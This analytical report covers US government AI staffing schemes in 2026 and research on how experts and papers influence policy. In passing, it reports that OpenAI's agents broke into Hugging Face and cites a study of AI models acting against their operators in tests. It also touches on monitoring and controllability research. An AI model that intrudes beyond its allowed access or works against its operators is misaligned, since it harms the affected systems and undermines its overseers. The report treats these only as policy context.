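Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI models on 2 June and a national security memorandum on AI at about the same time. Both followed the alarm in April over the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model. The order gave officials 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a way for developers to show models to the government before release. The law firm Latham & Watkins stresses that participation is voluntary and that the order creates no licensing system. Even so, Austin and Barsky (2026), in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*, call the order a notable shift for an administration that had left AI companies almost entirely alone.

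The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. It directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit technical AI staff faster.

Horizon published a guide to the offices involved, *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, when it launched the fellowship. The Treasury, which had done very little AI policy six months earlier, now had to run a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds and help design the classified test. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly led much of the order's drafting, had a few dozen staff and had just lost some of its AI specialists. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, had to order other agencies to fix their defences faster. According to Horizon, some agencies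 with important roles had only "a small handful" of full-time staff working on AI, if that. Horizon had reason to emphasise the shortage because it was advertising a fellowship, but the president's instructions to hire AI staff suggest the White House saw the same problem.

### Whom Horizon wanted, and on what terms

The main fellowship helps people start a career in government. For the emergency programme, Horizon wanted people who could be useful on their first day, and it encouraged former officials to apply. Ogar (2026), in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*, lists cybersecurity, machine learning, biosecurity and China among the relevant fields. Ordinary fellows would typically have two to six or more years of experience, and senior fellows ten to fifteen or more. All fellows had to be US citizens and would work in the executive branch. The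 posts are full-time and last a year, according to fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026).

Pay starts at $170,000, 31 percent more than the standard salary for Horizon's 2027 class. Senior fellows will get at least $250,000, far more than most of the career officials around them, so staying on would mean a large pay cut. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, had wanted to avoid this problem in 2023. Horizon seems to have decided that getting experts in quickly mattered more than keeping them.

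Security clearances limit how quickly the programme can place fellows. Horizon warns that a full clearance for intelligence work can take a year or more, as long as the fellowship itself. It therefore preferred applicants who had a clearance or had held one before. Others could go to offices whose work is largely unclassified, such as CAISI or parts of the Energy Department and the Treasury.

This changes who gets in. People with clearances have usually worked for the government, the military or a defence contractor, unlike most academics who study how AI models deceive their trainers. An emergency programme will therefore tend to bring back people like Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott of RAND, who already knew how government worked, and bring in fewer researchers from outside.

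Applications closed on 22 July, and Horizon planned to interview and test candidates over the following weeks. More than four months after the deadline, there seem to be no public reports of where the fellows went. Some may be waiting for clearances, and security offices rarely announce junior staff. But the programme promised placements "as soon as possible", and Horizon usually publishes its fellows' placements.

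### Tech Force

The largest of the government's own schemes is Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched in December 2025. OPM wanted 1,000 technologists a year, mostly early in their careers, for terms of one or two years. It finds and assesses the candidates, and agencies hire and pay them. Most of the work is modernising old computer systems and bringing AI into agencies. LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, notes in *US Tech Force* that the list of projects did not include testing advanced models for danger, and argues that it should.

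Tech Force uses a legal power called Schedule A, which lets agencies skip the rating and ranking of applicants that makes ordinary federal hiring take about 100 days. Hiring has still been slow. Agencies began seeing candidates in about April 2026, and by May they had hired roughly 200 people, of whom ten had started work. About 60 were at work in June and 500 in mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). OPM had aimed for 1,000 by September. At the average pace since June, nearly 90 people a month, it would reach 1,000 in May 2027.

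FedScoop reports that officials have publicly given different reasons for the delay. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, blamed slow onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs a government programme that vets cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult, and was then on administrative leave for a time because of the post. Neither reason has much to do with finding willing engineers, so more donor money would not solve the problem.

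Tech Force is much larger than the fellowships, although its hiring has been slow. About 500 people started work through it in its first year, while the Horizon call that Binghamton University posted in July 2026 lists a total of "100+" fellows and alumni. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in a year.

Tech Force raises questions about companies' interests rather than donors'. Roughly thirty companies support it, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir. They can nominate employees, who must resign or take unpaid leave, and OPM expects most team managers to come from these companies. OPM also expects these employees to keep company shares they have earned but not yet received, and ethics offices may have to check case by case whether those shares conflict with an employee's work. Fortune (2026) has reported concern about conflicts of interest,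 which extends to OPM's director, Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A Google manager who oversaw an agency's choice of AI tools while still owed Google shares would have a more direct interest in the outcome than any donor to Horizon is known to have.

### Outside experts on call

The June memorandum also gave OPM 120 days, until about early October, to start setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve". Members would keep their outside jobs and help the government when it needed them. The memorandum does not specify how many people would join, who would pay them or what would count as a need.

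Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the idea of a reserve novel and untested, and expects trouble with clearances, private-sector pay and intellectual property. A researcher at an AI company who helps an agency find flaws in a rival's model would learn things the rival wants to keep secret. The reserve could suit academics better, since they have fewer commercial conflicts and could help without giving up their research. But they would have less influence than fellows, because they would arrive only once an official knew what to ask.

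CAISI tried something similar in December 2025, when it called for outside experts, guest researchers and non-profit partners. Guest researchers usually stay on the payroll of a university or other home institution, so CAISI can get specialists it could not afford to hire. But this arrangement depends on outside funding, which for research on catastrophic risk often comes from philanthropists.

### Posts that belong to the host

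The Presidential Innovation Fellows are a smaller and older federal scheme, with 17 fellows in 2026. The General Services Administration, which runs shared services for the government, hires them as full-time federal employees and lends them to agencies for a year, with a possible second year. Presidential Innovation Fellows' *Work with us* lists their pay at the bottom step of GS-15, the highest ordinary pay grade, which is about $170,000 a year in Washington. Candidates must pass skills interviews before an agency can choose them. Agencies normally pay for the fellows, so the scheme needs no donors, but an agency with a shrinking budget may stop asking for them.

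Representative Nathaniel Moran went further in October 2026 by deciding to hire an AI fellow on his own staff for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Moran told Irwin that the fellow would work only on AI, alongside a legislative aide. He does not sit on the committees that handle most major AI bills, so he could not count on their specialists.

Moran was already interested in AI safety before he had a fellow. In late June he introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require leading AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. That was about a month before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He also co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down or slow their models. If he gets a strong safety bill passed in 2027, the fellow will have helped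 an office that was already committed to the issue.

House rules make it hard for outsiders to pay for such a post, so Moran will presumably pay the fellow from his office budget. That frees the fellow from suspicion about donors. Unlike many of the party's committee jobs, the post will survive the Republicans' loss of the House, but it depends on Moran's interest in AI and his re-election.

### Speed, pay and independence

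| Route | Who pays | Annual pay | Progress by early December 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Rapid Response Fellowship | Horizon, which relies on donations | $170,000–$200,000 or more; senior fellows from $250,000 | Applications closed in July; no reported placements | One year |
| Tech Force | The host agency | About $150,000–$200,000 | About 500 at work, eleven months after launch | One to two years |
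| Presidential Innovation Fellows | The host agency | About $170,000 | 17 fellows | One year, renewable |
| Moran's AI fellow | Presumably his House office | Set by the office | Recruiting for January 2027 | The 2027–28 Congress, if Moran wishes |

The executive-branch schemes differ little in pay. The government can come close to Horizon's ordinary salary, but not its senior one. Horizon's main advantage is that an office can take a Horizon fellow without using its own budget. This matters most at an agency like the Treasury, which suddenly had AI duties it had not budgeted for.

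Moran's arrangement and the Presidential Innovation Fellows are the most independent. Horizon depends on philanthropists, some of whom outsiders can't identify. Tech Force has no philanthropic funders, but its managers come from companies that sell to the government. The schemes therefore suit different kinds of work. For example, a former Nvidia engineer may be an excellent choice to rebuild a tax database but a poor one to write rules for chip exports.

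Anyone now in these posts who serves only a first term will finish before the next presidential inauguration, in January 2029. The schemes may not last that long. The Presidential Management Fellows, a federal programme for people early in their careers, ended in 2025 after decades. On average, half of its finalists in the previous ten years never found a federal job, partly because agencies had to pay the Office of Personnel Management $8,000 for each one they hired. The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme is more secure because Congress wrote it into law in 2017.

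Fellows who want to stay also need a quick way into permanent jobs. LawAI recommended letting people who finish Tech Force take federal jobs without competing against the general public, as Peace Corps volunteers can. Newhouse (2026), in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*, reported on a House bill with the same aim in November. Without such a change, most of Tech Force's first class will finish their terms in 2027 and 2028 and have to apply like anyone else.

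### How quickly expertise leaves

Permanent jobs are not safe either. CISA lost about a third of its staff in the year before June 2026, according to Horizon, and was on its third acting director. The agency had more than 3,000 staff at the start of 2025, so it lost around a thousand people, about twice as many as Tech Force had put to work across the whole government by November. The president still gave CISA more work in the June order.

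This weakens the case for judging fellowships by how many alumni take permanent government jobs. A fellow whom CISA hired permanently in 2024 could easily have been out of government by 2026. Donor-funded fellows have some protection from budget cuts, because dismissing them saves the host no salary, but they have no protection from an official who doesn't want them there.

CAISI's leadership has been unstable. Collin Burns, an AI safety researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became director in April 2026 and held the post for less than a week. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns and resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, then became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent leader in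 November.

Changes of leadership can undo a fellow's work even if the fellow stays. Someone who spends six months persuading a director that a particular test matters has to start again when a new director arrives. The TechCongress fellows who joined CAISI in 2025 will have worked under several directors if they are still there.

### Working for an administration hostile to effective altruism

Burns's departure is the best evidence of how this administration treats people from the AI safety world. Dmytro Sizov (2026), summarising The Washington Post for a Ukrainian news site, writes that unnamed sources said officials had pushed Burns out because of the earlier job at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. If the sources were right, Burns's expertise was not enough to keep the job. A Horizon fellow's connection to effective altruism is weaker than Burns's to Anthropic,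 but since September senior officials have attacked the movement by name. Horizon's emergency applicants had applied in July, so any still looking for a host that autumn faced a much worse political climate.

The administration has not been consistent, though. By June, Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency to test and strengthen commercial AI models, according to Small Wars Journal. In August, Horizon held a careers workshop in Washington with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) promised participants meetings with senior AI officials from the administration. The administration probably sees the director of CAISI as a political symbol but values engineers for finding security holes. A fellow in a junior technical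 post would probably attract less hostility than Burns did.

Some safety research can enter government under other names. The June memorandum orders agencies to prioritise research that makes AI reliable, robust, "steerable" and "controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Researchers who study how to keep advanced AI under human control work on the same problems. A fellow who knows their research could help an agency choose good tests without discussing extinction risk.

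The fellow would find it much harder to argue for limits on AI itself. The memorandum's main aim is to get the most advanced models to soldiers and intelligence officers faster, and it treats control mostly as ensuring that the government, rather than a company or an adversary, can direct a system. An official who wants that will welcome a method for detecting when a model ignores instructions, but has little reason to welcome advice to delay the model's use until the method works well. The fellow can therefore bring this administration techniques from safety research, but probably could not persuade it to adopt the policies that many safety researchers conclude are needed, such as mandatory licensing.

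The public will find it harder to check what such fellows achieve. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI's staff were reporting to the White House and that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. A researcher there can still explain a danger to officials in person, but outside scientists can no longer check the evidence for mistakes.

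## Experiments and surveys on whether people or papers carry research into policy

In the AI cases, people and papers usually reached government together, so a single case can rarely show which mattered. Researchers in other fields have run better comparisons. Some chose legislators or mayors at random to receive research, and others followed aides, or ideas that had already been tested, through government for years. Most of this work concerns taxes, health and children, where the evidence tends to be firmer than in AI safety.

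### Personal contact in Congress

*Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, describes the closest thing to a test of a fellowship, a randomised trial in the US Congress in 2019 with 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers. The team asked some offices what evidence on children and families would be useful, trained researchers in how Congress works, and arranged meetings between the offices and the researchers. The other offices received only publicly available research resources. The trial therefore compared contact with researchers to written material alone.

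Over the next six months, offices that met researchers were 23.3 percent more likely than the other offices to introduce a bill on children or families containing research language. The two groups were about equally likely to introduce bills on the subject, so the meetings seem to have changed what the bills contained. About 60 offices introduced a bill with research language, so the gap was between six and eleven offices. Staff who had met researchers also put 7 percent more value on research for understanding issues, the slow kind of use that Carol Weiss thought most common, but no more value on it for settling a decision or winning an argument.

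The team defined "research language" broadly, counting any bill that cited a study, reported statistics or called for new research. A bill asking an agency to study foster care could therefore qualify without drawing on any finding. The team did not measure whether the bills passed, and its own staff ran the programme it was testing.

Offices seem to want this help. In an earlier pilot, ten congressional offices made 79 requests for evidence, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*. A 2025 evaluation of a Texas version, *Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators*, found that training made researchers feel much better prepared, but it did not survey the legislators.

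A fellow differs from these visiting researchers in spending a year in the office and doing whatever work the host assigns. Permanent aides are a closer match. Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, used employment records from 1997 to 2011 to look for aides' influence. If aides influence the members they work for, two members who have employed the same aide should behave more alike than their parties, districts and seniority would predict. Their model was:

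y = ρWy + Xβ + ε

Here y is each member's score, Wy is the average score of the members who share staff with that member, X covers traits such as party and seniority, and ε is the unexplained part of the score. The key number is ρ. If it is 0.04, a one-point rise in linked members' average score goes with a 0.04-point rise in the member's own score. The table gives the estimates with 95 percent ranges.

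| Staff whom members shared | ρ for effectiveness at passing bills | ρ for voting record |
|---|---|---|
| Senior staff, such as chiefs of staff | 0.043 (0.010 to 0.096) | −0.003 (−0.029 to 0.020) |
| Senior staff and policy aides | 0.013 (−0.015 to 0.037) | 0.028 (0.013 to 0.047) |

Both reliable effects are small. Fellows most resemble policy aides, and including them in the analysis produced a detectable link with voting but not with passing bills. The link with voting may partly reflect aides choosing to work for like-minded members. Montgomery and Nyhan tested for this by checking whether members were already similarly effective before they shared senior staff. They could not distinguish that estimate, 0.027, from zero or from the main result of 0.043, so they advised against treating the effects as entirely causal.

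The study also covers only a narrow kind of movement. Twelve percent of senior and policy aides worked for more than one member, and fewer than 50 of nearly 13,000 worked for both parties, so the data include few cases comparable to a fellow taking an idea from a Democratic office to a Republican one.

Changes in staffing usually affect every office at once, which leaves researchers no comparison group. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* describes a rare exception. In 1995 the House abolished its legislative service organisations, groups of members that had their own staff. Their leaders lost help that other members had never had, and the author used that difference to estimate how much losing staff reduced a member's effectiveness. This is evidence that staff help members legislate, but it doesn't show that staff change which ideas members pursue.

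### What a written finding can do

The best evidence that research can change policy without anyone joining the government comes from Brazil, where mayors can adopt many policies on their own authority. In the first of two experiments reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, worked alone on a tablet to estimate how much an early childhood programme would help children in their own town. They could then bid lottery tickets to see a real study's results, and the average bid was worth about $36. Officials who saw a result moved their estimates towards it, and by more if the study was large, though about a quarter did not change their estimates at all.

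Nobody was in the room to persuade these officials, so the study came close to testing the effect of writing alone. However, it measured their beliefs a few minutes later, not policy.

The second experiment did measure policy. Hjort's team randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention and invited them to a 45-minute talk on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those who came also got a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32 percent of municipalities whose mayors had not been invited sent such letters. Attending the talk raised a municipality's chance of sending them by 10 percentage points. Only 38 percent of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation raised the rate by about four points.

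A speaker presented the findings in both experiments, so neither shows that a document can change policy on its own. But the contact lasted less than an hour, and no researcher joined a mayor's staff. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may just have learned that reminder letters existed, and that a recommendation without the evidence might have worked as well. The letters were cheap, easy to send and unlikely to provoke opposition. A compute threshold is much harder to adopt, because companies may fight it and no single official can pass it into law.

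*From GRID to gridlock*, a study of AIDS policy, compares the number of major scientific papers on HIV in each year with what Congress did in the next. Each additional paper was associated with about 0.8 more bills, but with no reliable increase in hearings or laws. A worsening epidemic could have led to both the papers and the bills, so even the association with bills may overstate the papers' effect. Introducing a bill is easy for a member of Congress, and Congress has also introduced AI safety bills without passing them, which fits the same pattern.

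### Habits inside the organisation

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 US cities. In each trial, city staff and behavioural scientists had tested new wording for a letter or email, for example to get people to pay overdue fines. Two to six years later, the cities were using the new wording in only 27 percent of cases, although cities that help to test an idea should be the most likely to act on the results. The table shows how adoption varied.

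| Comparison | Adoption rates |
|---|---|
| City already sent a similar message / message was new | 67% / 12% |
| Largest third of effects / smallest third | 38% / 17% |
| City's contact for the trial still worked there / had left | 33% / 19% |
| Larger cities / smaller cities | 32% / 22% |
| Clear positive result / negative result | 30% / 25% |

Whether the city already sent such a message mattered far more than any other factor. If it did, staff only had to change the wording. A new message needed someone to take charge of sending it, and most cities sent nothing after the trial. Researchers and nudge specialists who forecast the results expected adoption to differ by 11 percentage points between existing and new messages, but the actual gap was 55.

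The team also asked city staff what would help them adopt successful ideas. A decision by leaders to make adoption a priority came near the top, and stronger evidence came near the bottom. In the team's reanalysis of the Brazilian data, the talk seemed to have more effect in municipalities that already sent taxpayers some kind of communication.

The result most relevant to fellowships is that adoption was 14 percentage points higher where the city's contact had stayed. With only 73 trials, though, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

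Existing routines might explain why the chip controls outlasted Biden's reporting rule. The Commerce Department already had a system for export licences, while the reporting rule needed a new one. Britain's AI Security Institute is a counterexample, because it was entirely new and has lasted through two changes of prime minister. But it had the backing of leaders, which the city staff had named as a key factor.

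### What officials say they need

Officials say they want both people and papers. *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) collected 145 studies of what helps or hinders the use of evidence. Access to research was reported as a help in 65 of them, collaboration in 49, and clear, relevant and reliable findings in 46. When the review grouped the factors, contact and collaboration helped in 98 studies, organisation and resources in 99, and the qualities of the research or researchers in 95. An earlier review of 24 studies, all on health, had ranked personal contact first.

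These counts measure how often studies mentioned a factor, not how much it mattered. Most of the studies relied on interviews or surveys, and only 11 reported observing evidence in use. Researchers wrote almost all of the studies, and they may overrate the value of meeting researchers.

California legislators gave similar answers in interviews for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*. They unanimously favoured creating or expanding independent research agencies, and supported policy fellowships and more contact with universities. One wished that academics would call more often, so that bill ideas came from evidence "instead of lobbyists". But Congress's decision to stop funding its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 suggests that legislators don't always use the help they ask for.

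### Counting AI papers in government documents

Overton, a database of policy documents from around the world, records what each document cites, so researchers can use it to trace the influence of papers. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, looked up more than 18 million papers published between 2010 and 2019 and found that policy documents had cited 3.9 percent of them at least once. According to *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026), government documents are less likely to cite academic research than those of other organisations in the database.

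That study also found that policy documents increasingly cite one another, partly because Overton now recognises more of these references. This matters for AI safety because an idea may pass from a technical paper to a think-tank report and then to an official memo. If the memo cites only the report, citation counts credit the think tank but not the original paper. Citation counts also miss ideas that officials hear from colleagues.

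*Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development* (Cabral and Salles-Filho, 2024) is the closest study on AI, and it maps the research behind AI policy documents. The number of such documents has risen substantially since 2018, and they mostly cite research from prominent journals such as Nature and Science. The study covers AI policy in general without isolating safety. Much of the work that mattered in the AI safety cases, such as *Frontier AI Regulation* and CSET's chip briefs, appeared outside such journals, so a count of journal articles would miss it.

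Nobody seems to have published a count of AI safety papers cited in government documents. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* lists 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with an American author, 21 percent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. No congressional aide can read even one percent of these in a year, so someone has to choose which few reach the office.

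Party also affects which papers policy documents cite. A study in Science of 25 years of American policy documents, summarised by The Journalist's Resource, found that congressional committees under Democratic control cited research more often than those under Republican control, and that the two parties' documents had very few studies in common. A paper that one party cites may therefore never reach the other in writing, so a person who works with both could be useful.

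Surveying congressional staff or British civil servants about where they got their ideas on AI risk would fill some of these gaps, but nobody seems to have done so. Researchers could ask each respondent to name the last person and the last document that changed their mind.

### The case for talking to officials

Several people who work on AI policy think the field already produces too many papers. The head of CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, argued in mid-2026 in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that companies and governments are ignoring good ideas they already have. The post estimates that US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate and proposes a ratio of one to one, or even three advocates for every researcher. The director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, had estimated three researchers per advocate in *An Activist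 View of AI Governance* and called most of the research too abstract to help. Both writers ran organisations that would gain from such a shift, and the director's series began with an appeal for donations.

Asya Bergal of the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, wrote that many people joining research organisations such as RAND and GovAI would do more good by building up the field, which includes recruiting and training others. CeSIA's head cites this with approval. Coefficient Giving already pays for such programmes, so Bergal's argument also supports the funder's past decisions.

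The best evidence for the advocates' position is how seldom officials hear from independent experts. In 2023 senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. In 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, the word "takeover" appeared once, although a reader pointed out that about 7 percent raised some concern about loss of control. These figures don't show that hearing from experts more often would change policy.

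The post cites discouraging evidence on persuasion. In research on doorstep conversations, ten minutes of careful discussion moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small amount. CeSIA's head concludes that one meeting with a minister's adviser will achieve almost nothing and that advocates have to keep coming back. Fellows have an advantage because they see their colleagues every day.

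A reader of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, another post in the Center for AI Policy director's series, argued that pressure can backfire. In this reader's view, persuading the Biden administration had "sort of worked" but had then turned Republicans against policies they had been neutral about. Another reader thought the opposition was weak and could be overcome. A paper is less likely to cause this problem, because officials of either party can use it without allying themselves with its authors.

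Events may also persuade more people than advocates do. CeSIA's head concedes that the release of Anthropic's Mythos model may have raised more awareness of cyber risk than all civil-society groups combined. But officials in the meetings that followed suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, and they needed someone they trusted to explain what was real.

The same post also undercuts the choice in its title, because its author relies on a research paper about AI models that act against their operators in tests. The author now uses the paper in every presentation to policymakers and considers it the best available demonstration of the danger, and an advocate without it would have much less to show them.

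### Why the two are hard to separate

The people who entered government had often written the papers themselves. Saif Khan wrote CSET's chip briefs before joining the National Security Council, and Jade Leung co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* before advising a prime minister. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists producing analysis and training people as the organisation's two ways of helping decision-makers, and describes expertise inside government as "uncomfortably scarce". In 2025, 74 people took GovAI fellowships, and alumni of its programmes went on to the US Senate and the AI Security Institute. Governments and companies also asked its researchers for advice more often. If one of those alumni uses a GovAI paper to design a test, both the person and the paper deserve credit.

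A person and a paper can also have a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 office in 100 would take up an idea with no help, 2 after receiving a brief, 3 after receiving a fellow who didn't know the research, and 15 after receiving a fellow who did. The brief alone adds one office and the fellow alone adds two, but together they add 14. Eleven of those 14 come from the combination and can't sensibly be divided between the person and the paper.

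With $1 million, a funder could support about five fellows at the cost of the first Horizon class, or several researchers for a year. Fellows are probably the better use of the money if nobody in government understands the existing papers, but researchers probably are if the fellows would have no good papers to use.

### A study that could separate them

Congress is a good place to test whether fellows carry research into policy, because more offices want fellows than can have them. A programme could ask each fellow to name two or more offices they would be equally happy to join, then choose between them by lottery. The offices that lost would be a fair comparison group, since they also wanted a fellow and the fellow was equally willing to join them. Without a lottery, researchers could compare the offices that fellows ranked first and second, but this would be less reliable because a fellow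 may prefer an office that is already more interested in the subject.

To test the papers, researchers would then send short research briefs to a random half of the offices in each group:

| | No briefs | Briefs |
|---|---|---|
| No fellow | What offices do anyway | Effect of papers |
| Fellow | Effect of people | Effect of both together |

Before the study began, the researchers would list the policy ideas in the briefs. Coders who did not know which offices had fellows would then look for those ideas in bills, letters and hearing questions. Surveys of the permanent staff at the start and end of the year would measure changes in thinking that don't appear in writing.

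The main difficulty is finding enough offices. If 20 percent of offices without a fellow took up one of the ideas, compared with 40 percent of those with one, researchers would need about 80 offices in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. TechCongress places about 15 fellows in Congress a year, so it would need more than five years to place 80 on its own. Testing whether briefs work better in offices that have a fellow would take roughly four times as many offices, or about 640 in total. Congress has only 535 voting members, so that study would have to run over several Congresses or include state legislatures.

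Fellows also help other offices, and an office that lost the draw might find a fellow elsewhere. Either would make the effect of having a fellow look smaller than it is.

Political objections would be a bigger obstacle to such a study than the statistics. A fellowship programme that recorded whether its fellows spread particular ideas would look like the influence operation its critics suspect it of being. An independent university team could reduce this problem by publishing the list of ideas in advance and including several that AI companies like and several that they don't. The programmes could help now, with very little effort, by giving such a team their records of which offices asked for a fellow and didn't get one.
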